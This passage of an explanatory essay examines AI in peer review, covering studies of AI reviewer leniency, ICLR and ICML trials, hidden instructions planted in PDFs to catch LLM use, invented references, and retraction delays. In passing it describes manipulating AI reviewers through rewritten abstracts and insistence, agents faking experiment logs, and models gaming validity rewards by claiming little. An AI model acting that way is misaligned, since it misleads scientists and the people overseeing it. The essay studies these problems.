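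Invented results can fool people too, as the experts' scores for CycleResearcher's papers suggested. Wang and colleagues also found that AI reviewers scored papers 0.72 points lower when the prompt said they came from a lesser-known institution, and they cite research showing that human reviewers favour well-known authors as well.

Baumann and colleagues reply that human faults are easier to tolerate because they differ between reviewers. One reviewer dislikes long papers, another likes theory, and some of these errors cancel when an editor combines the reviews. A trick that works on one person may fail on another, whereas a rewrite that raises the score from one copy of a model should do the same with every copy. The rewritten abstracts gave this argument some support, since they often raised scores from models other than the one they were written for, though less often than from that model.

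Averaging several reviewers' scores helps less when the reviewers share errors. Suppose three reviewers are each typically off by 1 point. If their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 1/√3, or 0.58 points. If half of the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, the average is typically off by √(0.5 + 0.5/3), or 0.82 points, and adding reviewers cannot bring that below 0.71.

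Jiang and colleagues prove that a larger panel is more reliable, but their result assumes independent reviewers. It says that the chance of a panel landing on the wrong side of the pass mark is at most

exp(−Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ))

where M is the number of reviewers, σ² is the variance of a single score, a and b are the lowest and highest possible scores, and γ is the distance between the pass mark and the score the panel would give on average if it reviewed the paper many times. On a scale from 1 to 10, with γ and σ² both equal to 1, the limit is 69% for three reviewers and 2% for thirty. The "wrong side" here means the side away from the panel's own average opinion. If polished wording has moved that opinion above the pass mark, a larger panel only makes the mistake more certain.

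Measurements by Baumann and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers have a lot in common. Their scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. They also reused the same questions across unrelated papers, and such generic questions are unlikely to find a flaw specific to one paper. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

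The correlation of 0.15 with human scores is much lower than the 0.62 that Fichtl and colleagues report for GPT-5, although both groups used ICLR 2026 papers. Both samples were small, and the prompts differed. Fichtl and colleagues gave the models the conference's reviewing guidelines and had them write each part of the review in turn. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a single prompt, so their study may understate how well AI reviewers can perform.

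Stronger models do better on some measures. GPT-5 ranked papers far better than the two open models, and o3 noticed more signs of fabrication than o4-mini or GPT-4.1. But GPT-5.1 gave way to insistence more than Gemini 2.5 did, and rewriting raised GPT-5.4's scores as well as GPT-5.1's. These experiments don't cover the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

The AI reviewers in these experiments also had no code, data or logs to examine. Jiang and colleagues left such checks out to match how most venues review papers. Reviewers trained to cite evidence from the manuscript, such as ProReviewer, might be harder to sway with a new abstract, but they would still have only the manuscript's account of the experiments. An AI reviewer that could request logs would have found that the fabricated papers had none.

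## Do human reviewers become more lenient when they use AI?

In tests, AI reviewers scored papers higher than people did, but at the large conferences people still assign the scores. A person who drafts a review with a chatbot can ignore its assessment of the paper, so reviewers who use AI may be no more lenient than those who don't. Researchers have looked for an effect in conference records, and two conferences have run randomised trials.

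### Two reviews of the same paper

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) estimates that reviewers used AI for at least 15.8% of the 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. The estimate is the share of reviews flagged by GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, minus the roughly 1.7% that GPTZero flags among reviews from before ChatGPT. The true share is probably higher, because the estimate doesn't correct for AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed. Nearly half of all submissions had at least one AI-assisted review.

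They then compared the scores given to each of 3,357 papers that had at least one AI-assisted review and at least two human ones. The AI-assisted reviews scored papers 0.14 points higher on average on ICLR's scale from 1 to 10 (95% confidence interval, 0.08 to 0.19). The gap was larger for papers that another reviewer had disliked. When a human reviewer gave a paper the lowest possible score, its AI-assisted reviews were about 0.45 points higher than the remaining human ones.

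Both scores in each comparison are for the same paper, so the paper's topic or quality can't explain the gap. But the scores come from different reviewers. Those who use AI may be busier, less sure of the subject or more generous, and might have given higher scores without it. The comparison also doesn't distinguish a reviewer who let a chatbot judge the paper from one who used it to fix the grammar.

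To study acceptance, Russo Latona and colleagues paired each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none. The two papers had the same number of reviews and matched on all but one score. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 plus an AI-assisted review could be paired with one that had human scores of 5, 6 and any third score. ICLR accepted about 40% of the papers with an AI-assisted review and 37% of the others, a gap of 3.1 percentage points. The gap was 4.9 points among papers whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, close to the threshold for acceptance.

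The borderline result is sensitive to hidden bias. The analysis assumes that each paper in a pair was equally likely to draw the AI-assisted review. Russo Latona and colleagues calculate that the result might no longer be statistically significant if a hidden factor that also helps acceptance had moved that chance from 50% to more than about 52%. Fashionable topics, for instance, might create such a bias by attracting both reviewers who use AI and editors who are keen to accept. The researchers matched papers by topic, but only about a fifth of the pairs shared a keyword.

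### Favouritism or leniency?

Language models tend to prefer their own output, so reviewers who use AI might be especially kind to papers written with AI. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for this in more than 125,000 pairs of a paper and one of its reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They estimated from its vocabulary how much of each text a model had written, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the share was above 15%. The ICLR data are the most useful, because ICLR also publishes the reviews of papers it rejects. These are the average scores for 2024 and 2025 combined:

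| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews were more lenient toward papers written both with and without AI assistance, but they seemed to give the AI-assisted papers an extra 0.38 points. This difference hardly changed when Sharma and colleagues adjusted for the papers' subject areas.

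AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than unassisted ones, especially to AI-assisted papers, but the gap between AI-assisted and human-written papers shrank a great deal when reviews of the same paper were compared. Among 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review, scores from AI-assisted reviews were 0.34 points higher for AI-assisted papers and 0.24 points higher for human-written papers. This 0.10-point difference was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.058).

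Sharma and colleagues also adjusted for quality by setting aside one human review of each paper and sorting the papers by that review's score. AI-assisted reviews gave papers scored 3 or lower about 0.4 to 0.5 points more than human reviews did, but gave good papers hardly any more. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of papers scored 3 or lower and 2.2% of those scored 8 or higher.

Together, these two facts can look like favouritism towards AI-assisted papers. Suppose AI-assisted reviews add 0.5 points to every weak paper and nothing to any strong one, whether or not the paper was AI-assisted. If 80% of AI-assisted papers and 40% of other papers are weak, the average bonus is 0.4 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.2 for the rest. The reviews appear to favour AI-assisted papers, although equally weak papers get the same bonus.

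When Sharma and colleagues repeated the comparison within each quality band, they found no statistically significant favouritism in any band. They call the apparent effect spurious, and most of it probably is. But the four bands contain only 173, 66, 65 and 29 AI-assisted papers, too few to rule out a modest preference. A separate analysis that compared scores across papers still found favouritism of about half a point for papers of middling quality.

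"Quality" here is also another reviewer's score, so the adjustment controls for approval. A sound but dull paper may get a 3, and a paper with an error that nobody noticed may get an 8.

Reviewers who use AI seem to override much of its leniency. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers by itself, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, and its scores for human-written papers at ICLR 2025 were about 1.6 points higher than the human reviewers' scores. Reviewers who used AI gave scores only about 0.24 points higher than those who didn't, perhaps because they asked the model to be critical, lowered its score, or used it only to expand a review they had already planned.

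Area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, use AI too. Sharma and colleagues found signs of it in about 49% of their written summaries at ICLR 2025. For papers with the same scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the summary was AI-assisted. The chairs were probably not copying a model's verdict, because GPT-4o, given the same reviews, would have accepted 19% of a sample of 230 papers, while the conference accepted 46.5% of them. Chairs may find it easier to let AI write the summary when they accept a paper, because they mostly have to summarise the reviews, whereas they have to argue for a rejection.

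### AI feedback on human reviews

Conference records can't show how the same reviewers would have behaved without AI, so an experiment has to assign AI at random. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) did this at ICLR 2025 in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* They randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews and sent AI feedback on 18,946 of them. Their system, built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from June 2024, read the paper and the review, then flagged vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It never saw the reviewer's scores and did not suggest new criticisms.

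Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, but all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Authors' replies were afterwards 6% longer in the group selected for feedback, and reviewers' responses to them were 5.5% longer.

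These results measure how full, clear and engaged the reviews were. Thakkar and colleagues did not count the errors reviewers caught in the papers, and the system was not built to find errors. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama. The system pointed out that a table already gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The new question is more useful to the authors, but neither question tests the paper's claims.

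The conference accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that is not statistically significant. With about 11,500 papers, the margin of error is a little under 2 points, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the 3.1 points at ICLR 2024. The average change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups either. Feedback of this kind is also a milder use of AI than having a model draft the review.

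### What reviewers did in 2026

By 2026 many reviewers had gone further. ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers in its retrospective on that year's conference. Pangram, the company whose detector the *Organization Science* editors used, estimated that AI wrote 15,899 of them (21%) in full and was involved in more than half. Pangram sells the detector, and *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) points out that the estimate has not been peer reviewed. Pangram tested the detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and reports that it never mistook a fully human review for a fully AI-written one. That test provides little evidence about how the detector handles reviews that people wrote and then asked a model to polish, which detectors often class as AI-written.

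ICLR did not ban reviewers from using language models, but it required them to disclose that use and held them responsible for whatever the models produced.

Area chairs seem to have given AI-written reviews less weight. Baumann and colleagues examined 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with both human and AI reviews. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average score about 82% of the time in the human reviews, but only 71% of the time in the AI reviews. The chairs may have found the AI scores uninformative, or they may have recognised AI-written reviews and discounted them. Such reviews are often recognisable. Of 58 reviews that authors publicly accused of being AI-written, Pangram classed 86% as fully AI-generated.

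ICML was stricter. It banned reviewers from using language models in 2025 and introduced two policies in 2026. The conservative policy kept the ban. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. Authors could require the conservative policy, and did so for 29% of papers. Most large computer science conferences either ban reviewers from using AI or allow only similarly limited help.

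ICML enforced the ban with the hidden marks that Recht described, instructions in each PDF for a language model to include two particular phrases in its output. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) announced in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the conference had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers had broken the rules. These reviewers had to review in return for submitting their own work.

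The trap caught only people who gave the whole PDF to a model and left the model's phrases in the review. It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, even though the organisers had excluded reviewers already caught.

### A randomised ban

ICML's *LLM Policy* had announced that the conference would assign some papers and reviewers to a policy at random, partly as an experiment. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report the results. Of the papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random tenth to the ban:

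| | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The organisers also randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either. For 940 papers, Kim and colleagues could compare a review written under the ban with one written under the permissive policy. The average difference in score was 0.002 points (95% confidence interval, −0.07 to 0.07).

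This result is evidence about the policies, and how strongly it suggests that AI does not make reviewers lenient depends on how far the ban changed what reviewers did. Pangram classed 48% of the randomised reviews under the ban as human-written, and 35% of those under the permissive policy. By that measure, the ban removed AI-written text from only about 13 reviews in 100. If such text made each review half a point more lenient, the ban would shift the average by only about 0.07 points, which is at the edge of what the trial could detect.

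The survey suggests a bigger change in behaviour. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% of reviewers said they had used a language model, 69 points more than under the ban, though the respondents were volunteers and many had chosen their policy. If the 69-point difference is right, the trial rules out a leniency of more than about 0.1 points (0.07 divided by 0.69). This doesn't contradict the 0.14 points from ICLR 2024, which is only about 0.08 on ICML's shorter scale. Kim and colleagues argue that disobedience alone can't explain the lack of an effect, because the policies did change how much reviewers used AI. That seems fair for large effects, since even the smaller estimate of that change is enough for the trial to rule out reviewers being as lenient as GPT-4o was on its own.

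Sharma and colleagues had warned that the permissive policy could let in more weak AI-assisted papers. The acceptance rates show no sign of this, but weak papers could have replaced stronger ones without changing the overall rate.

Area chairs rated reviews written under the permissive policy 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for review length halved the gap, and there was no difference in the comparison within papers. Kim and colleagues are cautious about these ratings. They acknowledge that AI-written reviews may look better than they are, and they cite a NeurIPS 2022 experiment in which evaluators gave higher marks to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information.

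About 76% of reviewers who used AI said it improved their reviews, and about the same share said it saved time. A few were less comfortable using it, and one admitted having sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment."

### What participants thought of AI reviews at AAAI

AAAI supplied AI reviews itself rather than banning them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes the pilot that Verma reported on. Each paper's AI review was clearly labelled, appeared alongside at least two human reviews and cost less than $1. The system examined each paper in five stages, including a correctness stage in which it could run code to check the mathematics. Its reviews contained no score or recommendation.

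Every paper got an AI review, so the pilot had no comparison group and can't show how the reviews affected acceptance. Biswas and colleagues instead surveyed authors, reviewers and chairs, collecting 5,834 responses about individual reviews. Of those who answered about an AI review, 53.9% found it useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest advantage in identifying technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2). They also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors.

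These answers measure approval. Respondents said the AI reviews were better at identifying errors, but the survey did not establish which of the alleged errors were real. Respondents also chose whether to take part, and authors, who had a stake in the outcome, favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and chairs did. Biswas and colleagues tested validity more directly by running the system on papers with planted flaws, where it found substantially more of them than a plain language model did.

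Of the reviewers and chairs, 13.8% said an AI review had changed their view of a paper, and 55.6% said it had not. Nearly half agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and about as many agreed that it missed points a human would have caught.

### How many papers change places

The largest estimate of an effect on acceptance is from ICLR 2024, where about 3,660 papers had at least one AI-assisted review. If that review raised each paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points, the conference accepted about 113 papers that it would otherwise have rejected, or 5% of the 2,260 it accepted. But conferences aim for a rough number of papers, so most papers accepted this way displace others. If the number of places was fixed, part of the 3.1-point gap comes from the other papers' lower chances, and only about 57 papers were accepted in place of others.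 For comparison, the NeurIPS experiments with two committees suggest that rerunning the review process would lead to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers.

The effect on soundness would be smaller still. If 30% of the 57 papers that got in were unsound, compared with 20% of the 57 they displaced, the conference would have published about six more unsound papers among more than 2,000. Nobody knows the real percentages, because none of these studies checked whether the accepted papers' findings were right.

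Reviewers may also have caught few errors before they used AI. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw that researchers had inserted, while GPT-4 could find some such flaws. If reviewers without AI miss nearly all such errors, an extra tenth of a point on their scores makes little difference to what gets published. It matters far more whether reviewers who use AI find more of the errors. At ICML 2026, about 41% of the reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used a model to check a paper's technical correctness, which the policy neither allowed nor prohibited. A conference could test whether this helps by planting errors in a few dozen papers, with their authors' consent, and randomising reviewers as ICML did.

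## Has the delay itself grown, and how could it be measured?

A conference that accepts a few more unsound papers does limited harm if other scientists expose them quickly, but nobody appears to have shown whether they do. No published study seems to match AI-assisted papers with other papers and compare how long errors went undetected in each, so claims that AI has lengthened or shortened the delay rest on indirect evidence.

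The closest thing to a measurement of the delay is a preprint by Saqr (2026), *Dissecting AI-related Paper Retraction Across Countries and Institutions*, which covers 3,974 retracted papers. The median time to retraction was about 600 days for papers that journals retracted for computer-generated content, and 672 days for the whole sample. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that AI-assisted papers are retracted slightly sooner.

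The comparison is too weak to support that. Saqr selected the first group by retraction date, November 2022 or later, so some of the papers may predate ChatGPT. A paper written with ChatGPT in early 2023 and retracted by the end of 2025 can't have stood for more than about three years, whereas older papers could stand much longer before retraction. Saqr also suspects that publishers retracted many of these papers in batches after auditing whole special issues, in which case the 600 days mostly reflect the publishers' timetable. The preprint also gives inconsistent medians for one Chinese university, between 570 and 640 days in the text and 1,238 in the table.

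Another figure, 550 days, comes from *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* (Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, 2026), which studied 335 retracted papers about AI, not necessarily written with it. Only two of the retraction notices gave the authors' use of AI as a reason. *The Long Tail of AI Errors* (D'souza, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells a citation checker, presents 550 days as the time that AI errors survive. D'souza appears to have misread this study.

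### Why retraction records can't answer the question

Sokolov (2026), in *Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026*, found that computer-generated content accounted for 23.6% of all retractions in 2025. But the number of retractions can rise without the lag growing. *Retractions in Rheumatology* reports that retractions in that field rose from 18 in 2000–2009 to 207 in 2020–2023, while the median lag stayed between 16 and 21 months.

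Recent papers also appear to be corrected faster because the slower corrections haven't happened yet. Suppose scientists expose errors at a steady rate over the four years after publication, so the true median lag is two years. One year after publication, only a quarter of the errors will have been exposed, with a median lag of six months. Papers from 2025 and 2026, when AI assistance was most common, are at this stage now.

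Comparing papers at the same age avoids this bias, but it can't separate a change in the number of unsound papers from a change in how quickly critics find them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ordinary papers are unsound and critics expose 20% of those within a year, while 200 of 1,000 AI-assisted papers are unsound and critics expose 10%. Both groups then have 20 exposed papers, even though detection is slower in the second. Telling the two situations apart requires knowing how many unsound papers nobody has found.

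Better detection tools also make the record harder to interpret. When a tool exposes a thousand errors that would otherwise have stood for years, retractions jump and the field's reputation suffers, even though errors are being caught sooner.

### What decides whether the wait grows

In a made-up example, a field has 100 unchecked claims, some of them wrong. Each year scientists pick 10 at random and check them decisively, and 10 new claims take their place. Each wrong claim therefore has a 10% chance of being checked in any year and waits 10 years on average, but about 35% will still be unchecked after 10 years and 12% after 20.

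If AI writing tools double the number of unchecked claims from 100 to 200 and scientists still check 10 a year, a wrong claim's yearly chance of being checked falls from 10% to 5%, and its average wait rises from 10 years to 20. If AI checking tools then scan all 200 claims and point scientists to suspicious ones, making a wrong claim twice as likely to be picked as it would be at random, the chance returns to 10% and the average wait to 10 years.

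In general,

average wait = N / (C × s × d)

where N is the number of unchecked claims and C the number of checks per year. The selection factor s compares a wrong claim's chance of being picked with its chance under random choice, and d is the probability that a check exposes the error.

| Illustrative case | N | C | s | d | Average wait (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
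| Twice as many claims | 200 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Tools also pick out wrong claims | 200 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Three times as many checks, but more persuasive errors | 200 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 17 |

The delay grows if N rises by a larger factor than C × s × d. Publication incentives and volume push up N. AI checking raises C and can raise s. If training on approval makes errors more persuasive, it lowers s, because a wrong claim no longer looks suspicious, and it may also lower d. Submission counts track changes in N fairly well, and tests with planted errors give a rough estimate of d. Nobody seems to have measured s for real published errors, although s decides the result in the last row.

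If a fifth of the 200 claims are wrong and a wrong claim is twice as likely to be picked as a sound one, the wait is 12 years instead of 10, because scientists are also more likely to pick the other wrong claims. The example also understates the wait by keeping the backlog constant, while real literatures accumulate. If 100 new claims arrived every year and scientists chose among everything published so far, a wrong claim from the first year would have a 74% chance of still being unchecked after ten years.

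### Errors that software finds in weeks

Software can look up every reference in every paper, so the number of checks no longer limits the detection of invented references. GPTZero, the company behind the detector used on the ICLR 2024 reviews, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). Its tool searched the web and academic databases for each reference and flagged those it couldn't match. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that a member of GPTZero's machine-learning team then checked every flag by hand. The published list has 100 confirmed cases in about 50 papers, including a reference that credits a real paper to "John Doe and Jane Smith".

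The findings came out less than two months after the December meeting. Employees of the company that sells the tool confirmed them, and *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) is not a second confirmation because it classifies the same 100 cases. A human checker can establish that a cited work does not exist, but can only infer from the kind of mistake that a language model invented it. In one case the authors replied that something had gone wrong in generating the reference, and supplied the real paper they had meant.

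Estimates of how many NeurIPS 2025 papers contain invented references differ. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) uses its own checker and estimates that about one in twenty contains at least two likely invented references. GPTZero's confirmed cases cover about 1% of papers, but that figure is a minimum because the company says it found hundreds more. The *Phantom References* scan cost about $0.04 per paper, or roughly $210 for all the accepted papers.

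In medicine, Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million papers and reported the results in a letter to *The Lancet*. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). An AI system separated invented references from badly formatted ones, and an editor at the evidence-review organisation Cochrane objected that the letter gives too little detail about how this worked.

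Papers can remain uncorrected after someone finds an error in them. Topaz and colleagues identified 2,810 affected papers, and publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of them by February 2026. Correction can take months even when critics raise the problem publicly. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial in an education journal with at least nine faulty references out of 31. The editorial appeared in May, and the publisher retracted it on 12 November.

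OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts had the shortest detection lag of all. Within a day the company withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, Retraction Watch reports. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts detected it. The papers were very prominent, which gave people a strong reason to check them. About 42% of the main results have machine-checked proofs, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects some of the remaining proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

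Most of the errors in these examples are shallow. The NeurIPS board told Goldman that a bad reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, and 91% of the papers found by Topaz and colleagues had only one or two bad references. The research-ethics specialist Mohammad Hosseini called such errors "low-hanging fruit". He worries more about real references that AI tools describe inaccurately or select with a bias. He says nobody can yet detect these problems. Errors that only new data would expose, such as a wrong finding about a drug's effect over five years, are even harder to detect.

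AI could shorten the delay in detecting shallow errors without changing it for other errors. If journals screened out every invented reference before publication, the average delay would rise simply because those shallow errors were gone, so a useful study has to report the delay for each kind of error separately.

### A study that would settle the matter

The study would start with a random sample of AI-assisted and other papers, matched by venue and year. Matching by venue is essential because Oppenlaender found that the median time to retraction ranges from weeks to years depending on the publisher. If AI-assisted papers were concentrated at a publisher that retracts quickly, they would seem to be retracted sooner for that reason alone.

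It is hard to sort papers by whether AI was used. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) used a classifier to sort health informatics papers into AI-assisted and independent ones, but compared their citations and authorship, not their validity. If a classifier put 20% of each kind of paper in the wrong group, the measured difference between equal-sized groups would be only 60% of the true difference. Because such a classifier detects AI-written text, it would also miss a paper whose author had an agent run the analysis and then wrote it up by hand. Asking authors directly and promising them anonymity would help.

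Auditors would get each paper's code, data and logs without knowing which group it belonged to. The researchers would randomly divide the papers into panels and audit one panel a year after publication, another after two years and a third after five. Just before each audit, they would record which papers had already drawn convincing public criticism. The share of unsound papers already exposed at each age would show how long detection takes. Keeping quiet about a dangerous error would be unethical, and this design would let the auditors publish their findings immediately, because no paper would be measured again after its audit.

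The organisers would also need the reviewers' scores from before publication. If approval does not track validity, unsound papers with high scores should take longer to detect than unsound papers with low scores. ICLR already publishes its scores, so it is a natural place to start.

The results could separate the three explanations. If AI-assisted errors take longer to detect than matched human errors, that supports the argument about training on approval. If the lag is falling in both groups, AI checking probably outweighs the other two effects. If it is rising in both, and fastest where submissions have grown most, volume is the more likely cause. More than one of these effects could be present at once.

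The sample would have to be large. Suppose that 20% of papers in both groups are unsound, and that after two years the field has exposed 10% of the unsound ones in one group and 5% in the other. An audit of 1,000 papers from each group would find about 200 unsound papers per group, of which about 20 in one group and 10 in the other would already have been exposed. A study of that size would detect the difference only about half the time. Raising the chance of detection to the usual 80% would require about 2,200 papers from each group in every panel.

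AI auditors make checking 4,400 papers more practical than it would have been a few years ago. At the 28 minutes per paper that GPT-6 Astra took in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, the job would take about 2,050 hours of computing. People would still have to settle the disputed cases. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), a language model reanalysed 180 published studies and produced a usable estimate for 169. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of those. Someone would have to work out whether the paper or the model was wrong in the other 34 or so. Where human analysts had also redone the work, the model agreed with the original studies at least as often as the analysts did.

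Matching can't remove every difference between authors who use AI and authors who don't. At *Organization Science*, the link between AI text and rejection disappeared when the editors compared papers by the same author, and a link between AI use and slower detection of errors could disappear in the same way. Giving research agents to randomly chosen labs would reduce this problem, but the results would take years, and by then the agents might no longer be in use. Audits of existing records would also miss errors that only new data would reveal, so a subsample of papers would need full replications.

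### Proposals that change the signal

Several proposals would reward authors, reviewers or models for something closer to validity than approval.

If a venue required code, data and logs at submission, software could read the files and rerun the code, so signs of unsound work could appear within days. Editors would also learn early which authors can't or won't provide these materials. In April 2026, a psychology journal published a survey on generative AI, and critics soon pointed out inconsistencies in its graphs. Retraction Watch reports that the journal later retracted the paper because the author would not share the data with the editors. Requiring the data at submission would have raised the question of whether the author would share it before the paper was published.

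The obvious way to game this is to submit a package that reproduces the published numbers but omits the discarded runs. An agent can also write plausible logs for experiments that never happened, just as invented justifications could get past the AI checklist assistant that You and colleagues mention. Logs that a computing provider records and signs would be harder to fake. Badges for sharing artifacts are a weaker guarantee, since the material may not run. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) describes persistent problems with access and running the code across 640 papers.

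**Random audits** take weeks or months, but authors respond to the risk as soon as the venue announces it. A small sample deters only if the penalty is large. If a venue audits 5% of papers and an audit catches 80% of unsound ones, an author faces a 4% chance of exposure, so the loss has to be at least 25 times the gain from a successful bad paper. The audit share in Liu and colleagues' game is high partly because authors who are caught lose only the acceptance. But a heavy penalty requires a reliable audit, because audits will sometimes wrongly flag honest authors.

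Authors can't predict which papers a random audit will select, but they can submit to venues that don't audit or make claims that an audit can't test. Untestable claims are the more worrying response, because they would push research towards the errors that already take longest to find.

Paying people for successful challenges and replications would raise both C and s in the waiting-time formula, since challengers would look for claims that are likely to be wrong. An invented reference can be detected in days, but a failed trial takes years, so challengers left to choose would look for invented references. AI tools could also flood a journal with trivial or mistaken challenges that someone would have to read.

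A deposit would discourage challenges that are unlikely to succeed. If a successful challenge earns $500 and an unsuccessful one loses a $50 deposit, filing is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 9%. A $500 deposit raises that threshold to 50%, but it would also put off students and others without money. Funders should pay for a careful replication whatever its result, because paying only for failed replications would give replicators a reason to do the work badly. These measures may have only a limited effect, since effort still declined in Smaldino and McElreath's simulations even with frequent replication and heavy penalties.

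In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the question and the methods, then commits to publishing whatever the study finds. Approval comes within weeks or months, before there are any results, so authors gain much less by making the results look better. They also have a reason to publish negative results that they would otherwise withhold. Sutherland wants something similar from OpenAI, which says it has thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Publishing those would show readers how often the model fails.

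Authors can cheat by running the study first and submitting the plan afterwards. This used to be very risky for a long experiment. An AI agent can now run a computational study overnight, so a venue would need independent evidence that the results didn't exist yet, such as data still to be collected or a test set held by someone else. A vague plan also lets authors choose the analysis later.

A developer could reward a model when later checks confirm its claims. This is the slowest of the five signals. If a developer releases a new model every six months and a check takes two years, the result applies to a model four generations old. Developers could avoid the wait by using old findings that scientists have already replicated or refuted, provided the model hasn't memorised the outcomes.

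Even when a paper has been retracted, AI training data often omits the retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, a 2026 study of a corpus of scientific papers used for training, estimates that the corpus contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. Developers could fix much of this with little effort, because public databases already record most retractions. In a related test, the open database OpenAlex correctly flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers.

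The choice of which outcome to reward is critical. Rewarding a model whenever nobody retracts its paper would reward undetected errors as much as true claims, which arguably makes it a worse target than approval. A model could also learn to claim so little that no later study could contradict it. Rewards based on random audits avoid the first problem, because a claim that nobody has examined gets no reward, and they shorten the wait from years to months. Avoiding the second problem would require a reward that also counts how informative a claim is.
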